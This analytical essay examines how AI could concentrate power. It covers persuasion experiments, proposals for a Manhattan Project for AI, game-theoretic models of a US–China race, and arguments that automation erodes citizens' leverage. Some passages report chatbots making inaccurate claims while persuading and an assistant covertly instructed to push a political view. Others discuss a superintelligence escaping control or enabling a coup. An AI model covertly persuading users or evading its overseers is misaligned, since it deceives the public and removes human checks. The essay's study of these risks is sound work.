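The largest experiment on political persuasion by AI is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and then rated it again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, they moved an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position across the conditions tested. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

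Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Small organisations could therefore build persuasive chatbots too, but they would still have to find users, which companies with popular assistants already have.

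The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, but it cut the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. With every setting chosen for maximum persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. People seem to respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes a lot of claims gets more of them wrong. The false claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves, because a model told to make things up was no more convincing.

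*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's support for candidates in real elections. The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Science in Poland reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American, and Smithsonian magazine reports an average shift of ten points in those countries. Americans may have moved less because most of them had already made up their minds about Trump.

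*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on people's votes at less than one percentage point. These chatbots made inaccurate claims too, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims.

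*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of chatbots and campaign advertising in two experiments involving 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, conversations with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college by 20 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least. None of the models in this experiment refused to persuade people, which suggests that companies hadn't trained them to refuse such requests.

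*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring added less than half a point, but they found a large advantage for conversation.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers had arranged for people to talk about politics. Velez and colleagues tested what would happen if a company secretly told its assistant to push a political view in everyday use. They built an assistant, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group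 used an ordinary assistant, then had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations). A single open conversation moved them ten times as far. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

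The assistant rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people whom the campaign reached moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark is evidently much weaker than a real argument. Users were also slightly more likely than others to find the assistant biased, and less willing to keep using it.

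A determined company could probably achieve larger effects than these. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that training could make models much more persuasive. People may also trust an assistant more after years of use than after a few weeks. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a major election. Politics may also come up rarely. They cite Anthropic's figures from September 2026, which show that about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude involved elections or voting.

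Suppose Halden's country has 30 million voters, and 20 million of them use its assistant. A 1-point shift among those users would move 200,000 votes from one side of a yes-or-no referendum to the other. This would change the margin by 400,000 votes, or 1.3% of the total, which could decide a close contest. However, the experiment's estimate on this measure was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Halden would also risk its reputation, because a hidden campaign has to appear in the assistant's answers, where outsiders can find it by asking the same questions repeatedly.

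A government that controls all the assistants in a country faces fewer of these limits. Users can't switch to a neutral rival if every company follows the same rules, and the government can forbid outside tests. It could also require people to have the open conversations that persuade best. Many Chinese officials and Party members already have to use Xuexi Qiangguo, an app launched in 2019 for studying Party doctrine, and a chatbot could argue with them about that doctrine for nine minutes a day. However, people who have no choice may be harder to convince than paid volunteers.

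These experiments also don't measure censorship. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a massacre may not change people's opinions, but they won't learn about the massacre from it. For a government that already controls the press, withholding information this way could matter more than persuading people.

### Allies without a common creed

If one ideology united the American alliance, its supporters would agree on the main questions of AI policy. They don't. The positions below are rough, and individuals in each group differ:

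| Group | Selling advanced chips to China | Overriding state AI laws | Building data centres faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalists | Mostly against | Mostly for | For |
| Accelerationists | Divided, with many for | For | For |
| Safety advocates | Mostly against | Against, unless federal rules are strong | Divided |
| Populists | Against | Against | Often against |

Populists here are people who distrust large companies and want to protect workers, families and local communities from them. They are an important part of Trump's coalition, but they often side against the AI companies he supports. In October 2025, his former strategist Steve Bannon and many AI researchers signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In a speech to technology investors earlier that year, Vice President JD Vance tried to reconcile the two sides by calling himself a proud member of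 both the techno-optimist and the populist tribes.

People who disagree about this much can still support the same policy. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers wanted less competition and benefited from having respectable people make the moral case. Andreessen has used the same comparison against safety advocates, whom he suspects of helping large companies get rules that keep out rivals. The comparison applies equally to his own side, because a company that wants cheap land for a data centre gains from both nationalists who talk about beating China and accelerationists who talk about curing disease.

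Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Each member of an alliance needs some reason to support it, but their reasons can differ. Ideology seems to matter more for justifying the alliance to outsiders. It has had limited success at this in the United States, where anger about data centres helped the president's opponents in the 2026 midterms. But a coalition held together only by interests is unstable, as Weber thought. For example, a nationalist who supports the AI companies because of China has good reason to turn against them when they sell chips to China.

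## Should the race for advanced AI be run as a Manhattan Project?

Some Americans who want to beat China to superintelligence propose copying the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A Manhattan Project for AI would deliberately merge government and AI companies, which Carvalho expects to merge gradually without anyone planning it. Its supporters mostly accept that this would concentrate power, but they think the likely alternatives, a Chinese superintelligence or one owned by a private company, would be worse.

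### The original project

The United States was slow to pursue an atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that one might be possible, but the committee Roosevelt set up did little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research, according to *IV. The Project*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

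The army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. He answered to the secretary of war and a small committee of scientists and officers, and through them to Roosevelt. At the peak in 1944, about 125,000 people worked on the project, most of them building or running plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Companies did much of this work under contract. DuPont built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or around $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

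Groves told workers only what they needed to know for their jobs, so most had no idea what they were making. Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy kept information from Americans more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the bomb's design to Soviet agents, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

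Congress didn't debate who should control the bomb until after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over at the start of 1947. But power stayed concentrated, because the law also gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and reactors and made most information about them secret. Companies couldn't own reactors until 1954.

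People who invoke the Manhattan Project today are usually thinking of its speed, secrecy, budget and single chain of command, and above all its aim of finishing first. They less often mention that the Americans, who were racing because they feared a German bomb, had good evidence by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else kept working on it.

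### From an essay to a federal programme

Aschenbrenner's essays made the idea popular in 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of AGI project, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies, without the government having to seize them. They would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

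In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation, calling for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). It proposed fairly ordinary means of doing this, such as long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies and priority for AI when supplies ran short.

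*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) offers a much more detailed plan, based on interviews with over 100 specialists. Harris and Harris concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project, because it knows about supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists doubted that the government could run frontier research day to day, so they propose a public-private partnership. Companies would build the AI, investors would share the profits from whatever the project could safely sell, and the government would pay for security and oversight. The government could hardly afford to do it alone. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the big cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

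The Department of Energy has also adopted the comparison. Its secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of science within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

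A year later, the Genesis Mission looks much more like a programme of research grants than a secret weapons project. It drew more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that applications came from all 50 states and that the chosen projects cover energy, basic science and national security. By October there were 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that the twelve second-phase projects announced that month share $159 million. That averages about $13 million each, a tiny fraction of what the labs spend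 on their models.

The department now describes the work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but Trump had ordered agencies to use that term, so it doesn't mean anyone in the programme is building a superintelligence. The mission does bring AI companies closer to the national laboratories. Nvidia has committed computing resources and expertise. Zhang reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to deny diverting other research money to it.

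"Manhattan Project" can therefore mean very different things:

| | Who does the research | Who decides what to build and release | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | State laboratories and contractors under orders | Officials | A state that commands companies |
| Public-private consortium | AI companies, probably merged | Officials and executives together | A state-company alliance |
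| Slogan for more spending | Companies, universities and laboratories, as before | Each of them separately | Ordinary grants and procurement |

The original Manhattan Project was run by the government but relied heavily on contractors. Aschenbrenner favours or expects a consortium, as do Harris and Harris, while the Genesis Mission so far belongs in the bottom row. Most of the arguments below concern the top two rows, because research funding such as grants for battery research is unlikely to cause a war or endanger democracy.

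### The case for a project

The risk of theft is probably the best reason for government involvement. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. A researcher at one lab told them of a running joke that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab". If China can copy each advance as it happens, American companies have no real lead, and speeding up their research helps China as well. Harris and Harris also describe attacks costing $20,000 that could disable infrastructure worth billions for six months. They think existing data centres can't be made safe against a hostile state, and want a new one built in a remote area, with intelligence agencies helping to protect it.

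Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders can't check it. Even if it is all true, the state could help several labs protect themselves without merging them. Fuchs's spying also suggests that a single secret project can leak, and a thief would then get everybody's best work at once.

A secure lead would also give developers more time. Aschenbrenner imagines developers who see warning signs in a new model and must decide whether to delay the next one by three months. A private lab that waits may lose its customers to a competitor, but a single American project well ahead of China could wait and still be ahead. Harris and Harris add that such a lead would guard against the worst concentration of power they can think of, a superintelligence under Xi Jinping's personal control.

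But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the government would use its lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on China letting the United States pull ahead. The plan then requires China to accept American terms, or the United States to disarm it with tolerable losses.

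Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, whoever runs the company that owns it might be able to overthrow the government. He observes that Americans keep nuclear weapons in check through elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by giving every large company its own arsenal. Those institutions have lasted for centuries, while AI labs' special governance structures, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

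But the nuclear chain of command is a worrying model. Gibbons explains that the American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, which makes most Americans uncomfortable. She sees a similar danger in AI, where one executive can release a model that other people might use to harm millions. Her comparison supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about chief executives but counts against his remedy, since moving the decision from an executive to the president still leaves it with one person.

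Harris and Harris recognise the problem and suggest safeguards. More than one person might have to approve a major decision, overseers would question researchers directly instead of relying on managers, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. They also propose funding that doesn't expire each year, and concede that this would mean Congress giving up some of its power over the budget.

Gibbons also cites the argument that releasing a generally useful model to the public has no nuclear equivalent. The Manhattan Project had no customers. A project that took over the frontier labs would take over systems that hospitals, banks and schools use every day, so it would have to either cut those users off or become their supplier. If it became their supplier, officials would gain the kind of power over the economy that Halden has over its customers.

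### Would rivals let it finish?

A project big enough to build superintelligence would be hard to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its energy use would give it away. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily spot, and argue that China wouldn't wait for the project to succeed. China would have good reason to stop it early, because it would be at America's mercy if the United States kept control of the superintelligence and would suffer along with everyone else if the United States lost control.

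Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start by spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems with malware, and eventually fire missiles at the data centres. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building them above ground and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone will deter any country from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

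This kind of deterrence could fail in several ways. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states see and disrupt the work. Deterrence also works best while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than outsiders had assumed, so future projects may be harder to find.

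Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would risk war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. A race could also increase the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, turns into a war.

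Harris and Harris reply that a private lab close to superintelligence would attract the same sabotage and be worse at defending itself. That is a fair point against relying on private labs, but their own plan would add to the danger because it calls for the American project to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the start. They accept that this risks escalation.

### What victory could cost

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the supporters' own assumptions to argue against a race. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But if both are true, the paper argues, a country would have to survive three dangers to win.

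One risk of a Manhattan Project for AI is war with China. If China can steal the project's work, it can keep up, and the United States gains little. Otherwise, an attack may be China's only way to avoid permanent defeat. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the United States wouldn't have the comfortable lead it was counting on to make AI safe.

The country could also lose control of its own AI. To gain a decisive advantage, it would need its AI to improve very suddenly, because other countries could catch up or intervene if progress were slow. Sudden progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. The original Manhattan Project faced a smaller version of this problem, because some of its scientists feared that the first bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set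 the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations suggested the real risk was lower. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more.

Finally, success could end democracy at home. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably also defeat the American army and police. A coup by the few people controlling it would therefore be much more likely to succeed. The shorter version of the argument, in AI Frontiers, adds that courts might be unable to enforce their rulings against them. Engineers could try to build a superintelligence that put the constitution above its operators' orders. But deciding how it should do that would take time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

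I think this is a strong objection to racing for complete military dominance. It has less force if AI improves gradually and the leader gets only an ordinary advantage, though there is then less reason to race in the first place. It also doesn't show that a government project would be worse than a private one, because a company that reached superintelligence alone would have the same power over the country and fewer established rules about how to use it. (Whether several projects would be safer than one is a separate question.)

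### Is a project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the government will take charge of superintelligence, whether or not it should. He thinks no state would leave such an important weapon to a start-up. But armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, which the US government has mostly bought from private companies. It keeps the final steps secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber, and leaves the rest of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of their production the state controls.

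AI might follow the more common pattern. If a general model is like electricity, and becomes a weapon only when the armed forces combine it with their own data and tools, the government can buy the model and keep the data and tools secret. The best objection is that a frontier model is much easier to steal than a power grid. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the most expensive step. This gives the government a strong reason to help guard the labs, but guarding them requires much less control than running them.

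Events so far only partly support the prediction. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to push Washington towards a project. In the summer of 2026 AI agents did break into real companies' systems, but the White House responded with a voluntary accord and a task force with no budget. His 2028 deadline hasn't passed, and a worse incident could still persuade Washington to start one.

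### Two payoff tables

Game theory can show why people who agree about the dangers may still disagree about racing. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China holds back | China races |
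|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help because each side gains by breaking them.

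Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI, suffer sabotage or end up under a tyrant:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **The US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States should still race if China races, but it now does better by holding back if China does too. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but so is mutual racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and think it describes the race for superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

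Suppose a side thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, and that racing alone is worth *x*. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth *xp* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *x*). If *x* is 1, a chance of just over one in three is enough. If *x* is 2, each side must think the other will probably hold back. If *x* is 3 or more, holding back is never the better choice, however much the sides trust each other.

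Katzke and Futerman argue that even imperfect checks on a rival could be enough to justify restraint, but this depends on how a country values each outcome. Their table assigns 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to being left behind. With these values, a country should hold back if it sees even a 12% chance that its rival will. A country that considers mutual restraint only slightly better than racing alone will demand much stronger proof that its rival will hold back.

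Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that includes the size of each side's lead and how much the winner gains over the loser. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model, and pausing removes the risk but slows a country down. They measure the cost of losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. For two equally matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, their formulas give the following results:

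- If losing control costs less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning, both countries race, as in the first table.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each country pauses if it expects the other to, as in the second table.
- If it costs more than 8.9 times as much, each country pauses even if the other races.

The two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets. A lead makes the country ahead more willing to pause and its rival less willing. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will agree to a mutual pause once the harm from losing control reaches 0.4 times the benefit of winning, but its rival will agree only at 2.8 times. An American project that increased the US lead could therefore make China less willing to stop. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight,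 since the 15% risk is a rough estimate from surveys and a real pause wouldn't remove all danger.

### Which facts decide between them

The risk of losing control matters most in both models, and experts disagree widely about it. Someone who thinks engineers will probably solve the control problem in time should set the payoff for racing alone close to 4. That payoff should be well below 3 for someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would probably escape control, and the payoff for mutual racing should be lower too. If mutual racing became worse than being left behind, a country in the second table should hold back whatever its rival did.

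It is also unclear how much the winner would gain. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. They also cite others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If these predictions are right, there is less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing, which makes restraint easier.

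Trust depends partly on what China is doing now. Harris and Harris say the race has already begun, citing a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. The figure is actually from a five-year financing plan by the state-owned Bank of China for the whole AI industry, so it is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite better evidence: Alibaba's chief executive plans to pursue superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. But that is only one company. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China's government isn't obviously racing, but warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

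Trust also depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman give an example where the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it should go ahead. Inspections that cut the second figure below 10% would reverse the decision, even if some doubt remained.

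Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case, because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. Their argument seems less convincing in late 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to much of the economy. Harris and Harris reject any deal that relies on trusting China, and expect chips that could monitor compliance automatically to take years. But they would like the American project to help develop such tools, so supporters and opponents of racing agree on some of the research to do first.

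The tables also treat each country as a single player with one set of interests. If victory would end democracy, racing alone might be worth only 1 to most Americans. But a president who expected to command the winning system, or the head of the company that built it, might still value racing alone at 4. The first table could then describe the choice as these decision-makers see it, even if the second is right for almost everyone else.

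## Could citizens lose the means to resist?

If a race to superintelligence could end democracy, most citizens would have good reason to stop it. They could vote against it, sue, strike, refuse orders or protest. Most of these methods work partly because rulers need people's labour and cooperation. Under Premise 4, the usual checks on power weaken, largely because AI could replace that labour and cooperation.

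### What rulers need people for

The Kapp Putsch of 1920 shows how many people's cooperation a ruler can need. Rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, and the army wouldn't fire on the rebels. But the trade unions called a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to release money to him. He gave up after four days. If software had run the trains, ministries and banks, and Kapp had held the passwords, he might have lasted much longer.

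Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their citizens for two reasons. Citizens can steer a government deliberately, above all by voting. Governments also can't function without citizens' work and cooperation, so even a dictator has to keep people reasonably healthy and willing to obey. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because no society has ever been without it. It takes several forms:

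| What people supply | What this has given them | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Schools, health care and the power to strike | AI and robots do the work, so a strike stops very little |
| Taxes | A say in what the government does with the money | Most revenue comes from AI companies' profits |
| Soldiers and police | The chance to refuse an order, or to let a hated ruler fall | A few operators direct surveillance systems and autonomous weapons |
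| Officials and judges | Discretion over how to apply a rule, and sometimes a leak to the press | Software applies the rule as written and never resigns |

Military technology has changed this bargain before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons might concentrate power if only a few governments could build good ones, or spread it if almost anyone could.

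### Why elites share power

During the nineteenth century, most Western countries gave the vote to people who then used it to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich allowed this to prevent revolution. Handing out money wouldn't have been enough, because the poor knew the payments could stop once the unrest ended. The vote gave the poor control over future taxes, which made it a promise the rich couldn't easily break.

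This applies only when repression is expensive. Elites may have to create democracy when repression costs too much and nobody believes their promises (Robinson and Acemoglu, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, 2005). Even after democracy is created, the rich have a motive to overthrow it because it redistributes more than the old regime did (Acemoglu and Robinson, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, 1999).

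Suppose, using invented numbers, that the elite would lose 20 by giving in to protesters. If it refuses, there is a 50% chance of unrest that would make it lose 60. Refusing therefore means an average loss of 30, so the elite loses less by giving in. Automation could reduce the loss from unrest to 20, because strikers would no longer stop production. Surveillance could reduce the chance of unrest to 20%, because the police would find the organisers first. With either change, the elite would lose less on average by refusing.

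| | Chance of unrest | Loss from unrest | Average cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 60 | 30 | Concede |
| Automation alone | 50% | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| Surveillance alone | 20% | 60 | 12 | Refuse |
| Both | 20% | 20 | 4 | Refuse |

With these numbers, either change alone is enough, so citizens could lose their leverage to surveillance while they still had jobs. In the last row, the elite would still pay up to 4 to avoid unrest, which might cover a small income and plenty of entertainment. AI could also make concessions cheaper. If growth meant that a comfortable life for everyone cost the elite only 3, the elite would still pay for it. But it would be much less willing to grant or preserve the vote, since that could cost it whatever the majority later decided to take.

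The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. A more exact test comes from Russia, which set up local assemblies with seats for peasants in the 1860s. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) found that peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often.

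That fits the theory, although it may look like evidence against it. Landowners who face constant unrest have to keep making concessions, so the peasants don't need seats to secure them. People whose strength is temporary need guarantees that will outlast it. Workers who expect AI to replace them are in this position, because they can strike now, but in ten years employers may not need their labor. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, these workers should use their strength now to demand rights that would be hard to take back.

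Elites may have had other reasons to share power. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to compete by offering public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours to a few. AI wouldn't obviously remove that reason.

### Who would end up with the power

Carvalho builds on Acemoglu and Robinson but thinks AI could separate the rich from everyone else more completely than feudalism did. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food, and custom gave him duties towards them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays cooks and gardeners, and owes tax on nearly all of these transactions. With good enough AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its house. There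 would then be no sales or wages to tax, and the family would have no material interest in whether anyone else was healthy or educated.

Such a family would probably depend on other people more than Carvalho suggests. The robots would need advanced chips, and he notes that a single Taiwanese company makes 92% of those, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. A few rich families might trade among themselves, as he also suggests, but they would need to control a very long supply chain.

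In Carvalho's scenario the government runs out of money. Drago and Laine expect it to have plenty from taxing AI companies, but to lose its reason to invest in people, which they call the "intelligence curse". For example, even if parents always want human teachers, a government that no longer gains from an educated workforce has less reason to fund schools. Competition makes this worse, because a country that spends its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spends it on more AI. Democratic institutions matter even more in this scenario than in Carvalho's, because the government has money and citizens can vote on how to spend it.

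Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population. He treats force and wealth as separate dangers. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people often have limits to how cruel they will be, but a drone army might need only a handful of operators. The danger from wealth could arrive while most people still have jobs. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP at its height, which would be around $600 billion today, and Amodei put Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion in early 2026.

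Kulveit and colleagues argue that no person has to end up in charge. In their account, each company and ministry hands more decisions to AI because its rivals do. Politicians stay in office but rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. The rich could therefore lose control along with everybody else, so the argument is only partly about concentration of power and also about loss of control.

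Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could make citizens more dependent. An employee who criticises a minister can look for another employer, but someone whose whole income comes from the minister's department can't. A basic income would relieve poverty, but it would also give the state economic leverage over its citizens, who used to have that leverage as taxpayers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped when AI could do half the work, the people who did the other half might become more valuable, and their strikes more effective.

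### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine named the problem after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have slower growth and worse government. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income from these resources a rentier state. Its rulers need workers to extract and export the resource but have little to gain from educating or taxing anyone else. AI could put more governments in this position, and the income from it wouldn't run out as oil does.

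Citizens have fared much better in some oil states than in others. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

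Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how threatened the rulers felt. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion and had good reason to buy support. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory and suggests that people can win concessions even when their ruler doesn't need their labour. But Omanis who gained clinics and schools still could not freely choose their ruler. Drago and Laine add that such rulers can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance could make revolt much less threatening to them.

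Norway has oil, a national fund worth over $300,000 per citizen and a stable democracy, but it was already a democracy with honest officials and a critical press when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway's government still needs its taxpayers because only about 30% of its revenue comes from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. No established democracy has yet had to survive with a government that doesn't need its taxpayers.

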